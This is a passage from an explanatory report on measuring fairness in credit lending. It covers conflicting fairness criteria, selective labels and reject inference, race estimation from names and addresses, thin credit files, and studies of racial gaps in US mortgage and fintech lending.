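| Equalised odds | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |

The last row shows that demographic parity and equal opportunity can hold together, but in that case young people who will default are approved more than twice as often as experienced people who will default.

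The formula also gives the size of the conflict. In the two-group example, the base rates differ by 18 percentage points and T exceeds F by 32, so under equalised odds the approval rates must differ by nearly 6 points. This gap widens as the lender gets better at telling repayers from defaulters. Auditors often have no repayment data and check approval rates alone. Bargh and colleagues conclude that if an auditor finds equal approval rates in two groups with different base rates, the error rates probably differ, and the audit will not reveal it.

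### What equal precision costs in credit data

A lender that has to choose one criterion could equalize precision across groups. Until recently, methods for doing this exactly relied on strong assumptions about the scores or left some applicants without a decision. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) worked out the best possible rule for scores with a finite number of values. They require groups to have equal precision and an equal false omission rate, which is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid.

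They tested the rule on FICO credit scores for white and Black people.

| | Precision, white and Black | False omission rate, white and Black | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate rule | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.8819 |
| Most accurate rule with both rates equal | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.8676 |

Overall, the lender makes the wrong decision for only about 1.4 more people in every hundred, but the published figures imply that most of the harm falls on Black applicants. A group's base rate b is the average of its precision v and its false omission rate o, weighted by the shares approved and refused, so its approval rate is (b − o) / (v − o). For Black applicants, the approval rate falls by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, whatever their base rate. For white applicants, it falls by at most about 4 points. As in the two-group example, the easiest way to raise precision in the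 group with riskier borrowers is to lend to fewer of them.

(The comparison treats a wrong refusal as no worse than a wrong approval, or the reverse. A real lender loses more on a default and would start from a stricter rule, so the size of the effect could differ.)

The equalised rule cannot use a plain threshold for white applicants, because the best threshold would achieve a lower false omission rate than Black applicants can have at the same precision. The lender has to add randomness and deliberately make worse decisions about white applicants. Benger and Ligett add that with more than two groups, a common pair of rates may not exist.

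### Why error rates differ under a single standard

If the criteria conflict, some of them may measure the wrong thing. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates do, because of a problem economists call infra-marginality. Whether a lender holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats applicants close to the threshold. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including those whose decisions were never in doubt.

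In the two-group example, the lender approves the second band and refuses the third in both groups, so it treats applicants at the margin identically. The true positive rates still differ by 36 points, because far more of B's repayers are in the top band and far more of A's are in the lower two.

Error rates can change even when the treatment of applicants does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors starting to pursue minor drug offences, which adds low-risk defendants to the pool and lowers the false positive rate. In lending, suppose an advertising campaign brings in 500 more applicants from B's bottom band and the lender refuses them all. B's false positive rate drops from 35.1% to 13.4% and its true positive rate from 77.9% to 62.6%, although the lender has not changed its decision about anyone.

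They also dispute the idea that unequal error rates are a sign of poor data. In the COMPAS data, their own risk estimates ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants, yet a threshold wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often, which corresponds to wrongly refusing them loans. They then blurred the estimates for Black defendants by merging high-risk and low-risk people, and the error rates became equal only when the blurred estimates were barely better than chance.

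This is a good reason not to treat a gap in error rates as evidence of a bad model. It is a weaker objection to Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal opportunity encourages lenders to collect better data. A lender that uses their method gains nothing by blurring its scores, because it could already make any decision that the blurred scores would allow.

### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel propose that decision-makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat equally risky people equally. For a lender, that usually means applying one threshold on a calibrated score to every applicant, so the lender never refuses a safer applicant while approving a riskier one.

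A lender that meets an error-rate criterion generally cannot use the same threshold for everyone. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proved that the best way to satisfy several of these criteria is to set a separate threshold for each race. In the example, a lender using the cheapest version of equal opportunity refuses people in B who have an 85% chance of repaying and approves some in A who have a 70% chance.

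A second argument for a single threshold is that it serves the applicants' own interests. Borrowers benefit from a loan but face fees and damaged credit if they default, and Corbett-Davies and Goel think that most side effects stay within the borrower's community. If the costs and benefits are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each group, and a lower one for a disadvantaged group would harm that group. But a lender bases its threshold on its own profits. If it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, it expects to lose money on someone with a 70% chance, yet the loan may still be worthwhile for the borrower. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the two thresholds may differ.

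In the 2023 journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues go further and argue that formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative by every goal the decision-maker has. Demographic parity does this in the example if the lender cares about profit and about lending to both groups. It approves 400 people in each group and earns 3,750. The lender could approve the same 400 people in A, keep all 700 loans in B and earn 4,500. Nobody in A would be worse off, and the only loss would be equal approval rates. Someone who values equal rates for their own sake can still prefer demographic parity, but has to accept that it means 300 fewer loans for B and no benefit to A.

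That alternative uses two thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they object to choosing those standards by matching error rates instead of looking at the consequences.

### Does an accurate score settle the matter?

The one-threshold position depends on the score being as accurate as possible, which can mean using group membership. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so COMPAS scores that ignore sex overstate women's risk. In one Florida county, women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that the score should take sex into account.

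The same reasoning is harder to accept in credit, because a score that used race would probably make it more difficult for Black applicants to get a loan. In the data of Bakker and colleagues, Black borrowers with a score of 650 fell seriously behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. Regulation B also forbids using race in a credit score, so a US lender cannot fully apply this reasoning.

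A more basic reply is that an accurate score may carry past disadvantage forward. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination can cause group differences in risk, but deny that this makes an estimate of someone's current risk inaccurate or the algorithm unfair. They worry more about bad outcome data, such as arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol. They think lending has less of this problem because the recorded outcome, failure to pay, is what the lender wants to predict.

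They are right about accuracy, but the reply holds even if the score is correct. If missed payments partly reflect childhood surroundings, as Bakker and colleagues found, a person can have an accurate low score and bear little responsibility for it. Estimating the risk does not settle whether the applicant, the lender or the public should bear the cost, which is a question about justice.

People's judgements of fairness also seem to depend on the cause of a gap between groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection models. When participants had no sign that the task was harder for one racial group, they preferred models that were equally accurate for each group. When separate models for each group had performed differently, they tended to rate a model that kept the difference as fairer. The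 researchers recruited participants through a university department, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn. Equal accuracy in a medical test is also quite different from equal access to loans, so the study is weak evidence of what loan applicants would accept.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

The available tests cannot identify the cause of a gap, which is a serious limitation if the cause matters. Hardt and colleagues describe two scenarios that the tests cannot distinguish, one resembling profiling and the other a score based on wealth.

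Both scenarios have two equally large groups, labelled +1 and −1. About 88% of the first group and about 12% of the second repay. In the profiling scenario, the lender sees a financial record, a number centred on +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, with the same random spread in both groups. It also sees the language spoken at home, which reveals the group exactly. The best predictor is the sum of the record and the group label. Two people with identical financial records therefore receive scores two points apart if their home languages place them in different groups.

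In the wealth scenario, the score is simply wealth, so equally wealthy people get equal scores.

Like equalised odds, calibration and equal precision cannot distinguish the two scenarios, because they use only the score or decision, group and repayment. Both scores are calibrated by group.

In both scenarios, the lender can achieve equalised odds by subtracting the group label from the score, but the effects differ. In the first, this removes the language spoken at home from the score and leaves the financial record. In the second, it gives two equally wealthy people different scores, raising the score of the one from the group that repays less often. Someone could reasonably support the first correction and oppose the second.

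More data may not help. An investigator with figures for language, financial record and wealth would find only that wealth equals the sum of the other two, which fits both accounts. To decide between them, the investigator would have to find out how people came to have their wealth and financial records.

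## How can error rates be measured when refused applicants never borrow?

A real lender could not fill in the tables for groups A and B, because it sees repayment only among the people it approves. For group A, it would know that 265 of 300 loans were repaid, but it would have no outcomes for the 700 people it refused. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the lender's decisions select which outcomes it sees. The lender often does not know applicants' race either, and its scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories.

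### What approved loans can show

Suppose the lender calculates the true positive rate from its borrowers alone. In A, it approved all 265 borrowers who repaid, so the rate is 100%. In B, it approved all 635, so the rate is also 100%. Among all applicants, the rates are 41.7% in A and 77.9% in B. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, proved that the gap in true positive rates among approved applicants is always zero, however large it is among all applicants.

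The mistake is easier to miss when a lender tests a new rule on old loans. Suppose the lender is considering approving only the top band. Among past borrowers who repaid, the new rule would approve 95 of 265 in A (35.8%) and 380 of 635 in B (59.8%), a gap of 24 percentage points. When refused applicants who would have repaid are included, the rates fall to 15.0% and 46.6%, and the gap widens to 32 points.

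Testing a model only on past borrowers can also distort forecasts of default. In a simulation from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), such a test predicted that about 1.4% of the applicants a model approved would default. The rate was 21% when the model was tested on a representative sample of new applicants.

Kumar and colleagues cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that, under certain conditions, a model trained on approved applicants favours the group that the lender used to treat harshly. If members of that group had to meet a stricter standard to get a loan, those who got one repay unusually well, and the model generalises from them to the rest of the group.

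### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues describe several methods, each with its own assumption.

| Method | What the lender does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | Scores refused applicants with the existing model and counts those below a cut-off as defaulters | The model works for people unlike its past borrowers |
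| Parcelling | Sorts refused applicants into score bands and sets a default rate for each, which can be higher than borrowers' | The lender has guessed the extra risk correctly |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the whole pool of applicants | The recorded features account for the lender's past decisions |
| Heckman-type model | Estimates approval and default together | Unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution |

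The hard cut-off can make this measurement circular. If the lender in the example uses its break-even point of 0.8 as the cut-off, it counts everyone it refused as a defaulter, and both true positive rates return to 100%. With a cut-off of 0.5, it counts the whole third band as repayers and the whole bottom band as defaulters. The rates are then 46.9% and 76.0%, a gap of 29 points instead of 36.

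*AI-BAAM* (2025) scored small Malaysian firms from their bank statements. Its model, developed on approved applicants, rated 256 of 264 rejected applicants as high risk and none as low risk. The study concludes that the rejections were not arbitrary, but the result shows only that the model mostly agrees with the earlier decisions, because nobody knows whether the 256 would have defaulted.

How much can be estimated depends largely on whether the outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among applicants with the same recorded features, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. This assumption holds if a model made every decision from those features alone, but fails if, say, staff overruled the model because of a court judgment that was not among its inputs. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*,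 show that the assumption lets an analyst estimate the trade-off between accuracy and fairness as a single curve. Without it, the data only narrow down where the curve could lie.

Even that assumption is not enough if the lender never approved a certain kind of applicant. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined Lending Club's records for 2012, which contain 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications. Nearly half of the applications (180,903) had a score below 660, and Lending Club rejected all of them. Estimating how those applicants would have repaid requires extrapolating from people with higher scores.

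Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in such estimates carry over to the true positive rate. Let r be the share of a group that the lender refuses, e the average amount by which it overestimates their chance of repaying, and q the share of the whole group that it counts as repayers after filling in the missing outcomes. Then

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / q).

If the lender underestimates every refused applicant's chance of repaying by 10 points, e is −0.1. A's measured rate rises from 41.7% to 46.9%, and B's from 77.9% to 80.9%. The same error raises A's rate more because the lender refuses 70% of A and only 30% of B. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to close the measured gap may exploit such errors and leave the true gap unchanged.

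Reject inference has a modest record. According to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), no empirical study of a simple method called augmentation had found a significant improvement. Kozodoi and colleagues got somewhat better scores from their own method but saw more promise in using refused applicants to test a model than to train it. Their test repeatedly draws random outcomes for refused applicants, based on an estimated chance of default. They used it to estimate AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The typical error fell from 0.123 to 0.011.

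*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) raises a more basic doubt by reanalyzing 9,780 credit applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. An earlier paper that shares an author had corrected these data for the missing outcomes. The 2026 paper reproduces that correction but argues that the data cannot determine the quantity the correction was meant to address.

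### Finding out instead of guessing

If a refused applicant has other debts, their repayment record on those can suggest whether they would have repaid the refused loan. In *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of US mortgages, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit records to check whether refused applicants fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. This method works if default on those debts is a good guide to default on the mortgage, but Blattner and Nelson could check this only among people who got a mortgage. It also doesn't account for the strain the mortgage itself would have added, and some lenders cannot realistically buy such records.

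Blattner and Nelson also used a natural experiment. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer neighbourhoods, and banks lend more freely there just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the default rate among applicants just below its usual threshold is 30%. The method is valid only if the examination changes nothing except the bank's leniency, and it can't measure default rates among people far below the threshold.

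The most direct way to measure these error rates is to approve some applicants at random. Monedo, an online lender in Spain, did this for 1,967 applications. In the random sample, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had chosen. Kozodoi and colleagues, who used the data, describe acceptance rates of 20–40% as typical of Monedo's past policy. If so, and if the two sets of borrowers are otherwise comparable, between 16% and 27% of the people Monedo refused would have repaid, and its true positive rate was between 36% and 72%.

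Random approval requires few assumptions but costs money. If the lender in the example approved 100 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group, it should expect to lose about 2,360 on them, nearly half its usual profit. Its estimate of the true positive rate would usually fall between 38% and 47% for A and between 75% and 81% for B. These estimates are precise enough to show that there is a large gap between the groups.

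A lender unwilling to pay can calculate bounds. If it assumes nothing about the people it refused, A's true positive rate could be anywhere from 27.5% (if all 700 would have repaid) to 100% (if none would). B's could be anywhere from 67.9% to 100%, so the lender cannot tell which group has the higher rate. If it instead assumes that between 30% and 70% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the ranges narrow to 35–56% for A and 75–88% for B, which no longer overlap.

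Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, applied this idea to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded about a third of them. Assuming that funded and unfunded applicants with the same features were equally risky, they found that a credit score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. When they relaxed that assumption, the difference could disappear only if they allowed unfunded applicants to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. A bank that finds a ratio that high implausible can conclude that the difference is real.

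The same exercise was less informative about the ROC curve. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as funded ones, the score's AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705, a range that includes both poor and reasonable performance.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

To compare groups, a lender also has to know who belongs to which. As Kumar and colleagues explain, Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask about an applicant's race. Mortgages are the main exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect and report it. Lenders may also ask in order to test their own compliance, if answering is voluntary, but few do. (Who inside a lender may see such data is a topic for a later section.)

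The usual workaround is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the CFPB has used in some of its enforcement cases. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname and updates this with the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races).

Here is the calculation for one applicant, with invented figures.

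| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Number living in this neighbourhood, per 100,000 people of that race nationwide | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 3.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Estimated probability | 84.5% | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The surname alone does not settle the applicant's race, but the address makes it likely that the applicant is Black. If the same person lived in a neighbourhood where the second row read 1, 4 and 2, the estimate would be only 20.8%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

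Blattner and Nelson used a variant that starts from the sequence of letters in a name and then updates the estimate with the applicant's addresses in 2000 and 2010. They assigned each person to the most probable category. The results correlated highly with the race that borrowers had reported on mortgage forms, but they could check this only for approved mortgages, so the check also has a selective-labels problem.

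Errors in these estimates of group membership distort the measured gaps. Suppose the method puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong group. The people labelled A now include 200 members of B, and those labelled B include 200 members of A. Measured approval rates become 38% and 62%, a gap of 24 points instead of 40. Measured true positive rates become 50.5% and 72.0%, a gap of 22 points instead of 36.

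A fairness correction based on the same labels would stop too early. If the lender kept its threshold for people labelled B and approved enough of the third band among people labelled A to equalise the measured rates, it would report a gap of zero. The true rates would be 61.2% for A and 80.4% for B, so more than half of the original gap would remain.

Random errors make groups look more alike, but BISG's errors are unlikely to be random, because the method relies on where people live. A Black applicant in a mostly white and prosperous area is more likely to be mislabelled as white, and perhaps more likely to get a loan. In the example, suppose the approval rate is 60% for the 200 mislabelled members of A and 40% for the 200 mislabelled members of B. The measured approval rates are then 26% for A and 74% for B, a gap of 48 points instead of the true 40. Without checking the labels against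 applicants' self-reported race, an analyst cannot know the direction or size of the error. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier research and recommends validating such proxies on data not used to build them.

### Thin files and noisy scores

Someone with one credit card and two years of history has a thin credit file, which gives a lender little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied in detail how thin files affect different groups, although their data are now old. They linked TransUnion credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017 to property deeds, marketing data and information on lenders. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

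The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. To test whether the model caused these gaps, Blattner and Nelson trained their own on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. Fitting a separate model for each group made almost no difference, nor did giving the groups equal weight.

Differences in credit files, including the number of accounts, past defaults and the mix of loans, explained much more of the accuracy gaps, at 46–53%. Scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The unexplained part of the gaps was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict,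 in which case a longer file would not fully solve the problem.

They also built a simulated mortgage market to estimate the effects of this inaccuracy. The random error in the simulated credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise raised minority approvals by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap in approval rates. For low-income applicants, the gain was only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also identified some applicants whom lenders should have refused. These figures come from a model that assumes perfectly competitive lenders, so they are rougher than the measured differences in AUC.

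Recent work on thin files uses other sources of information. *AI-BAAM* uses bank statements, and Kumar and colleagues cite research by FinRegLab, a US non-profit, which found that cash-flow data helped to predict repayment in every demographic group. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, used survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. They combined a simple model with a more complex one that corrects its errors. The combination was slightly more accurate than the simple model alone, with an AUC of 0.869. However, the share of people for whom it relied heavily on the complex part differed by 18 percentage points between rural and urban respondents, and by 32 points between people with at most primary schooling and those with more. Lenders would find it harder to explain refusals that relied heavily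 on that part. The model also predicts who has a bank account, not who repays a loan, so the study cannot show whether creditworthy people with thin files would get loans more often.

### Is the score noisy or biased?

A noisy score is too high for some people and too low for others, while a biased score is wrong in the same direction for a whole group. Noise and bias can lead to the same refusals yet need different remedies.

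Suppose the lender cannot tell A's second and third bands apart. It gives all 500 people a score of 0.76, their average chance of repaying, and refuses them because it breaks even at 0.8. The score is noisy but still right on average. Now suppose the lender can tell the bands apart but underestimates everyone in A by 0.10. The second band scores 0.75, and the lender refuses it again. Either way, only the top band gets loans, and A's true positive rate falls from 41.7% to 15.0%.

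The biased lender can discover its mistake because its borrowers in A have scores of 0.85 but repay 95% of the time. It can then raise the group's scores, if the law allows. The noisy lender sees nothing wrong, because its borrowers repay exactly as often as predicted. Raising scores would not help it, since lending to all 500 people would lose 1,000. Lending to only the 200 safer ones would earn 500, but to identify them the lender needs more information about each applicant, such as rent payments or bank statements.

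Bias and noise are harder to separate in real scores. Blattner and Nelson showed by simulation that if two groups differ in their underlying risk, noise alone can make people with the same score default at different rates, a pattern many readers take as a sign of bias. A noisy score contains less information about the individual, so the true risk of people with that score lies closer to their group's average. The different default rates that Bakker and colleagues found at a score of 650 could therefore come from bias, noise or both.

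### Default on what?

Even with complete data, error rates depend on the definition of default. Blattner and Nelson used applicants' other debts to judge whether they would default on a mortgage. Counting a single missed card payment as a default identified more of the people who would, but also many who would not. Requiring longer arrears had the opposite effect, and Blattner and Nelson settled on 90 days. Error rates also depend on the period over which defaults are counted. Rambachan and colleagues counted only defaults within five months, which would understate defaults in any group whose difficulties tend to come later. Kumar and colleagues add that a crisis such as a pandemic can raise one group's defaults for reasons that may not recur.

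The chance of defaulting on any account can be much higher than the chance of defaulting on the loan in question, as Hardt and colleagues' figures of 18% and 2% at a score of 620 suggest. Suppose the repayment probabilities in the two-group example refer to any account, and the chances of repaying this loan are 0.99, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.85 in the four bands. The lender's decisions stay the same.

| | Default on any account (A, B) | Default on this loan (A, B) |
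|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 63.5%, 81.5% | 91.2%, 95.8% |
| True positive rate | 41.7%, 77.9% | 32.1%, 71.7% |
| False positive rate | 9.6%, 35.1% | 8.0%, 31.0% |

Under the narrower definition, the groups look more alike in how they repay, but the gap in true positive rates grows from 36 to 40 points because many of the people the lender refused now count as creditworthy, and more of them are in A. This matches the gap between the approval rates, 30% and 70%, because the true positive rate is close to the approval rate when almost everyone would repay. Equal opportunity then requires nearly the same thing as demographic parity.

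## What gaps between groups have been found in real lending?

Mortgages are the best-documented loans in the United States. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most lenders to report each application, their decision and, in most cases, the applicant's race. Researchers cannot calculate true positive rates from these records because of the selective-labels problem, so they compare denial rates and prices, first for all applicants and then for those who look equally risky.

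### Mortgage approvals

In 2024, lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants for home-purchase mortgages, 21.0% of Hispanic applicants, 12.1% of white applicants and 10.1% of Asian applicants. These figures come from *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026), which analysed more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024. Over those years, the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants stayed between about 13 and 16 percentage points. *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025), by the National Consumer Law Center, a US non-profit, covers a longer period and uses a slightly different count. It found that denial rates fell from 36.5% in 2004 to 27.4% in 2024 for Black applicants and from 20.1% to 14.0% for white applicants, so Black applicants were nearly twice as likely to be denied in both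 years.

García and Garriga then compared applicants who were alike in the ways that public records show.

| Held equal in the comparison | Black–white gap in denials, 2024 | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 points | 8.5 points |
| Income and loan amount | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| Income, loan amount and type of loan | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| The same, plus debt relative to income | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| Income, loan amount, type of loan and lender | 7.8 | 4.2 |

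The drop in the last row suggests that Black and Hispanic applicants more often apply to lenders that reject many applicants. The remaining gap is not a measure of discrimination, because the public records leave out credit scores. García and Garriga estimate that the missing factors could account for all 7.8 points if they mattered only about a third as much as the recorded ones.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of the data, which includes credit scores. In 2018 and 2019, Black applicants' scores averaged more than 40 points below white applicants'. When they compared applicants with similar scores, debts, down payments and other risk factors, the gap in denial rates shrank to about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 percentage point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study from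 the early 1990s, which also used detailed underwriting files, had found a gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

The two papers also differ over what happens after the software makes its recommendation. Most large lenders run applications through an automated underwriting system, such as Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's, which cannot use race, before a human underwriter makes the final decision. Among applicants whom the software approved in 2024, lenders still denied 14.0% of Black and 5.3% of white applicants, and García and Garriga found a gap of 6.6 percentage points within the same lender. They attribute it to lenders' discretion, though they say legitimate factors missing from the data may contribute. Bhutta and colleagues stress that lenders often add stricter rules for all applicants, such as a higher minimum credit score, which minority applicants are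 more likely to fail. Their estimate of a 2-point gap accounts for both the software's recommendation and the credit score, so it is the better guide to unequal treatment of similar applicants.

They suspect that even 2 points is too high. Lenders that refused few white applicants with given characteristics had almost no unexplained gap, while stricter lenders had larger gaps. This would be expected if minority applicants had, say, smaller savings that the data do not record and strict lenders cared more about savings. But a lender that refuses hardly anyone has little opportunity to refuse people unfairly. Better evidence for their reading is that loans from stricter lenders performed better than the recorded risk factors would predict.

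Other studies are less reassuring. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also used industry-wide data with measures of creditworthiness and judged the remaining gaps in approval and pricing economically meaningful. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports gaps in access between minority borrowers and otherwise identical white borrowers, even when they dealt with the same loan officer at the same bank.

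Part of the disagreement is about what counts as discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues look only for disparate treatment. If a lender set a needlessly high minimum score for everyone that excluded more Black applicants, their method would treat those refusals as explained by the score. The method also takes the scores as given, although they note that discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, may have contributed to the differences between groups.

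Denial rates also leave out applicants who drop out. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, examined 37 million applications and found that Black applicants were 41% more likely than white applicants to leave an application incomplete and 13% more likely to withdraw it, after controls for the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood. In early figures for 2025, the data company iEmergent (2026) reports in a press release that about 40% of white borrowers' applications and more than half of Black borrowers' did not end in a loan. It did not adjust these shares for risk.

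### Mortgage prices and the rise of fintech

Gaps in price are much smaller than gaps in approval, and are usually measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). According to García and Garriga, the median interest rate on home-purchase loans from 2018 to 2022 was generally 12 or 13 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers. By 2024 it was 12 basis points lower, at 6.50% against 6.62%. The reversal is weak evidence about equal treatment because the medians compare different kinds of loan. Black applicants were more than twice as likely as white applicants to seek loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), whose insurance premiums are not part of the interest rate.

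A fairer comparison needs borrowers who pose the same risk to the lender. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) made such a comparison in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, using the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac handle default risk. These government-backed companies buy mortgages and cover losses from default, for a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. A lender that sells them a loan therefore carries little of the credit risk. If two borrowers have the same score and relative loan size but pay different rates, the lender can hardly justify the difference by default risk.

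Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest on loans to buy a home and 3.6 basis points more when refinancing. On a loan of $200,000, 7.9 basis points come to about $158 in the first year. The 2019 version of their paper reported smaller price gaps at algorithmic lenders than at face-to-face ones, and no discrimination in approvals at fintech lenders, which take applications online. It also estimated that discrimination across the market had led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015.

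In the less hopeful published version, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year. They found that fintech lenders' price gaps were about the same as other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some FHA loans.

Later work has also produced smaller estimates. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the study's estimate of the denial gap, 7 to 10 percentage points, did not control for credit scores. In their own data for 2018 and 2019, the unexplained difference in interest rates was 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Upfront fees also differed slightly.

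### Who gains from a better model?

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions of default on US mortgages from a traditional statistical method with those from machine learning. Switching to machine learning was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers. Yet, according to Bhutta and colleagues' summary of the work, more sophisticated models could slightly reduce the gaps in denials.

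Both can be true, because a sharper model spreads a group's estimates out. Take the third band of group A, where everyone appears to have a 70% chance of repaying, and suppose a new model separates them into equal halves with chances of 90% and 50%. The lender had refused them all, so it now approves half of them and A's approval rate rises. But imagine a lender that approves everyone and charges a rate that just covers the risk. If it loses the whole loan on a default, it has to charge 43% when the chance of repayment is 70%. It charges the safer half 11% and the riskier half 100%, so the average rate rises to about 56% although the group is no riskier than before. (Real rates and default risks are far lower, but the average moves in the same direction.)

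The mortgage model in this study was a simulation that no lender had adopted, but evidence from the market is roughly in line with it. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. *Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* (2025) likewise found that fintech lenders had smaller gaps in access but charged higher rate spreads and fees. Neither pattern proves that the algorithm is responsible, since different borrowers choose different lenders. There is also a selection effect, because a lender that approves people whom others would refuse tends to charge them more, which raises the average price for any group with many such borrowers.

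### The outcome test

Researchers who compare similar applicants can't rule out that the lender knew something they did not. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing loan outcomes instead. If one group's marginal borrowers, the ones who only just qualified, default less often than another's, the lender has held that group to a stricter standard. For example, if a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment from group A but only 80% from group B, A's marginal borrowers will default half as often as B's.

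Marginal borrowers are hard to identify, and because of infra-marginality, average default rates can differ between groups that faced the same threshold. In the two-group example, the default rates under the same threshold are 11.7% in A and 9.3% in B.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, avoid this problem by comparing profits. In a competitive market, a lender that prices risk correctly should expect about the same return on every loan, because riskier borrowers pay higher interest. Average returns should then be equal across groups even if default rates differ. The researchers obtained records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US fintech platform made in 2019, including every variable its model used. The platform's decisions were fully automated. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3–8.8% for white, Hispanic and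 Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%.

On this test, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and men for their risk and overcharged women. Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations. Caution did not appear to explain the gaps, because a cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns on them. Shopping around did not seem to explain the gaps either. They also appeared when the researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

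The risk model is the more likely cause. The platform withheld its own scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. The platform's prices are consistent with these errors. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Adding race and sex to the substitute model removed the errors, but US law prohibits lenders from doing this.

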